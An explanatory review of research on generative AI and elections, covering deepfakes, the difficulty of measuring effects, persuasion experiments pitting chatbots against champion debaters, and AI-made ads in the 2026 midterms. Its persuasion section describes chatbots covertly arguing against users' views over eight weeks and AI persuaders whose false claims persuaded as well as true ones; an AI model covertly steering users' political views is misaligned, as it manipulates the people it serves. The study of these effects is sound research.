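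The Munich Security Conference's October 2024 analysis shares that point about voters but adds three reasons that could easily change. Governments and AI companies had put up some barriers, including an accord that major technology firms signed at the conference that February. American campaigns were avoiding deceptive AI because they feared for their reputations. And the technology wasn't yet good enough for propagandists to switch from older methods they were already skilled at. Carr and Köhler therefore warned against complacency. Models have improved a lot since then, so the last reason has probably weakened the most.

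Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with Simon and Altay. Like Bateman and Jackson, they think realism matters little because misinformation works best on people who already agree with it. But they add that this may apply best to close, polarised races in which both main parties can already reach everyone. In a country where one side has far more money or controls the press, cheap content could make more difference, whether helpful or harmful.

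Simon and Altay concede that researchers need much better data. But they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, because a mass shift in votes would have left traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. They don't rule out subtler effects.

### More like a cancer than a heart attack

Dean Jackson, who had co-written Carnegie's calm January guide, took a somewhat darker view in October. He and Meghan Conroy wrote that the risks of generative AI to elections were "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack". They expected AI to make existing problems more common and deepen distrust over many years, rather than wreck a single election.

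Their conclusion rests on nine interviews, an expert survey and a day of focus groups in January 2024, and on events since then. The experts rated imagined scenarios by likelihood and impact, and none rated high on both. They thought three were very likely but only moderately dangerous: a flood of AI-written clickbait sites, a deepfake just before election day, and fabricated evidence of fraud. Several doubted that volume alone would achieve much. Campaign text messages had seemed to work in 2020, but by 2024 voters treated them as spam, and most people hang up on robocalls. One interviewee said an AI call wouldn't matter unless it could pretend to be your brother.

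The comparison with cancer is hard to test against a single election, as is Csernatoni's fear of a gradual loss of trust. The more specific harms that Jackson and Conroy describe are easier to document.

### Harms that don't change the result

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of a harm that a study of swing voters would miss. Someone made AI-generated sexual images of Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, during her 2022 campaign, and women standing in Bangladesh's 2024 election faced similar attacks. In Britain, deepfake pornography depicted several women in politics during the general election. Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that many of them felt distressed and "sick", and that such attacks could discourage other women from standing. If a woman decides not to run, voters have one fewer candidate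 to choose from even though nobody has been persuaded to switch their vote.

Local elections are another weak point. Thousands of journalists see a fake of a presidential candidate within hours, but there may be none to notice a fake of a council candidate, especially where the local newspaper has closed. Stockwell adds that voters may be more open-minded about candidates in smaller contests, so the experiments on national campaigns are least reassuring there. Before Chicago's 2023 mayoral election, a fake recording portrayed one candidate as endorsing police violence, and the Turing Institute found AI-made attacks on American candidates in 2024, including local ones. Nobody seems to have measured their effect on the results.

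Jackson and Conroy's experts agreed more on loss of trust than on any other harm, and warnings about AI caused some of that loss. In Britain, people accused a real parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such theories. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, had warned that telling people deepfakes would inevitably succeed could undermine trust in democracy. Simon and Altay make a similar argument and worry that attention to AI distracts from older threats such as restrictive voting rules and the intimidation of election officials.

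## Can the effect of AI on an election be measured, and does the 2024 verdict still hold?

The reassuring conclusions about 2024 rested mostly on counts of fakes and older research about campaigns, because hardly anyone had measured how AI-made content affects people. Of the 86 articles and reports on AI's harms that Lai and colleagues reviewed, only nine claimed to measure an impact. Thirty of the 86 came out in 2024, and most described possible harms rather than ones that had occurred.

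All nine relied on one-off surveys or experiments about a narrow topic. Researchers asked people to tell AI-made content from human work, asked how confident they were that they could, or tested whether seeing such content affected their memory. A voter in a real campaign sees thousands of messages, some of them repeatedly, and already has opinions about the candidates. Two other publications suggested ways to study a whole society, such as tracking trust over several years.

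The Carnegie workshop brought together sixteen people, some who investigate abuses of AI and some with experience in measuring change. They listed their fears and grouped them into seven areas: elections, health care, the courts, scams, natural disasters, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Working in pairs, they then tried to design a study for each area, and the same four questions came up repeatedly.

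### Four questions for any study

In six of the seven areas, the study's design depended on how it would detect AI-made content. People can look for mistakes such as badly aligned eyes, but this gets harder as AI tools improve, and detection software varies in reliability. Watermarks are also unreliable, because it is difficult to make everyone who offers a downloadable model add them. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes is an easier case, because it can record when it does so.

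Measuring AI's effect requires a baseline from before generative AI. Scams are fairly promising to study because authorities were already recording victims' losses, and a victim can usually find out afterwards whether the voice on the phone was real. For influence operations, researchers mostly have separate case studies, so nobody knows how much the operators used to produce. Some questions need two baselines. To find out whether fake scientific papers are eroding trust in science, for example, researchers would need the earlier rate of rejected and retracted papers as well as earlier polls on trust.

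Courts keep records and deal with a limited amount of evidence, so the effect of AI should be easier to measure there than in a more sprawling system. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing how often defendants won acquittal by claiming that evidence was fabricated, before and after AI tools appeared. Although they don't put it this way, that would be a fairly direct test of the liar's dividend.

Before blaming a false AI-made post for a change in people's behavior, a researcher would have to account for the other possible causes. After a hurricane warning, for example, officials can count who left and who stayed, but people also stay because the order never reached them, because they have pets or because they can't afford to go. This problem overlaps a good deal with the question about sprawling systems, which are hard to study largely because so many things could explain a change in them.

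An election does badly on all four. Observers miss many fakes and, as Wilde pointed out, have no baseline for public debate. Parties, news outlets, social media platforms and voting rules all affect one another. Even a general score for democracy needs many parts. Freedom House uses 25 factors to rate countries on political rights and civil liberties.

Lai and colleagues therefore recommend studying a smaller part of the problem, such as voter suppression. Giving people false information about where to vote is illegal in the United States, so state governments have records of incidents. Researchers could also survey people who had planned to vote, ask what information they consulted and check whether it sent them to the right place. They could then measure the harm as the number of people who would have voted if they had received accurate information. This is more manageable than asking whether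 AI damages democracy, but the answer would still depend on people's memories, and some who chose not to vote may blame a misleading phone call instead.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical election, 10,000 voters receive a false message in an AI-generated voice shortly before polling day, and 10,000 similar voters do not. Turnout is 49 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second. If the message caused the difference, it kept 100 people from voting, which could easily decide a council seat.

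But two groups of this size would rarely have exactly the same turnout even if nobody had sent a message. The usual 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 10,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 240 votes to a gain of about 40. Zero lies inside that range, so the researchers can't tell whether the message had any effect.

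Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point drop in turnout, and nearly four million in each to detect a drop of a tenth of a point. Real cases are harder to measure because whoever sends a fake chooses the targets, who may already have been less likely to vote.

The study would provide no evidence that the message suppressed the vote, since the same figures would be unsurprising if it had done nothing. But 240 people might still have stayed at home because of it. The study would make a drop of five points very unlikely, much as Simon and Altay ruled out only large effects in 2024.

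Both attitudes appear in *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a paper from the Endowment's California programme. George and Klaus report that some observers consider AI's effects on elections so far "overblown", and that others see problems such as voter disenfranchisement as the bigger threat. But they warn that deepfakes and misinformation could do more extreme damage in future. Their examples are Romania's annulled vote, where AI's role is doubtful, and AI-made audio and video in Nigeria's 2023 and South Africa's 2024 elections. The people behind those fakes were trying to influence the results, but George and Klaus do not estimate whether the attempts succeeded.

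Their survey figures may prove more useful. In summer 2025, only 8 percent of Californians were "very confident" that they could tell real from fake content online, and 57 percent were "very concerned" about the influence of deepfakes and other AI-made content on elections. If someone asks the same questions every few years, the answers could become the kind of baseline that was missing in 2024, although they don't measure harm.

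### Chatbots against champion debaters

A randomised experiment avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers know who talked to an AI, a control group provides the baseline, and random assignment guards against other explanations. But the setting is artificial. Since 2025 researchers have run several large such experiments on political persuasion, and the results are much harder to dismiss than earlier results on targeted ads.

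In one study, chatbots talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than campaigns usually get from video ads or digital flyers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and also found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Kalla had earlier co-written the review of campaign experiments that found an average effect of zero.

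*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. The researchers recruited 6,923 people online. In three of their four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group instead had a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

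The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
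| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

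The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinion moved, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants were bad at noticing which persuaders made things up.

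This weakens one part of the earlier scepticism. Many sceptics doubted that large amounts of content would persuade anyone, and they may still be right about posts that voters scroll past in a feed. But in a conversation that someone is actually reading, a large number of claims appears to be what persuades them.

The doubts about personalisation have held up better. Argyle (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that all of them changed attitudes, but neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The result on interaction is hard to reconcile with the debating experiments, although newer models may make better use of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' results do not depend on the AI knowing much about the person it is talking to.

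They also tested whether persuasion changes what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. However, £1 is a small stake, and giving to a children's charity is very different from changing one's vote.

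Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect or any effect on a new donation. A campaign could partly avoid this decline by holding its conversations just before polling day.

### Getting voters to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates reaching voters from persuading them, and calls these steps "receive" and "accept". Paid experiments mostly test acceptance, because the researchers have already ensured that people read the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) criticises the research as a whole for the same focus, and adds that studies rarely examine whether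 people consider political outreach through AI legitimate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether AI can persuade people who aren't made to sit through an argument. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

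The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 point. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

This is the best evidence so far that reaching people remains the main obstacle. But the two averages don't show why the covert version did so little. The policy may seldom have come up, or an argument slipped into a conversation about something else may be weak. If the first explanation is right, covert persuasion could work better on a subject people often ask about, such as the candidates in the last week of a campaign.

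An effect of one point may also matter if it applies to enough people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that run them could decide which positions a model will argue for. A company that did this secretly would reach more people than any troll farm has. But the experiment measured views on a single policy, and people often vote for their party even when they disagree with it about a policy.

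Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about how many voters AI persuasion would reach. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is difficult to reproduce with unpaid voters. Platforms may also limit reach by requiring users to prove who they are. The researchers are less hopeful that voters will ignore arguments they know come from an AI, because labelling messages as AI-made did not make them less persuasive in earlier studies.

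Felix Simon, who co-wrote the early 2025 case against panic, now accepts that AI can be very persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that this ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The case for calm now depends more on Simon and Altay's argument about reaching people than it did before.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects, but smaller ones could go unnoticed because, as with the 10,000 phone calls, few people are in a position to see them. Campaigns and covert operations have reportedly begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so there may soon be more to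 study.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. Carr and Köhler gave fear for a campaign's reputation as one reason campaigns made little public use of AI in 2024, but that fear no longer seems to deter many of them.

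The money paid for showing the ads, so it is a poor guide to how much of each ad was made with AI. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that their uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating an opponent. One of the more extreme ads, from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a fake version of Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

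More than 70 percent of the 220 videos carried no notice of AI use. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. The missing notices also make the ads harder to count. The researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals, and they describe the total in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) as an undercount. They were most likely to miss ads whose makers used AI well and didn't disclose it.

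Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, worries that an ad may influence viewers even when they recognise that it was made with AI, and that other viewers may stop believing anything. Both are plausible, but the amount spent and the number of ads cannot confirm either.

After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in the NPR story *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won in Texas, and that Republicans had lost races up and down the ballot. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. A shorter version, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), adds that data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Argyle's results give some reason to doubt how much that will achieve.

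The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Talarico's victory shows that the fakes didn't beat him, but he might have won by more without them. Likewise, Republicans bought most of the AI ads and did badly, but that doesn't show that the ads lost them votes, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterms regardless of its advertising.

A campaign could find out more by randomly choosing which households see an ad made with AI and which see a version made without it. It would need a very large number of households, and if one version worked better, the campaign would have good reason not to tell anyone.
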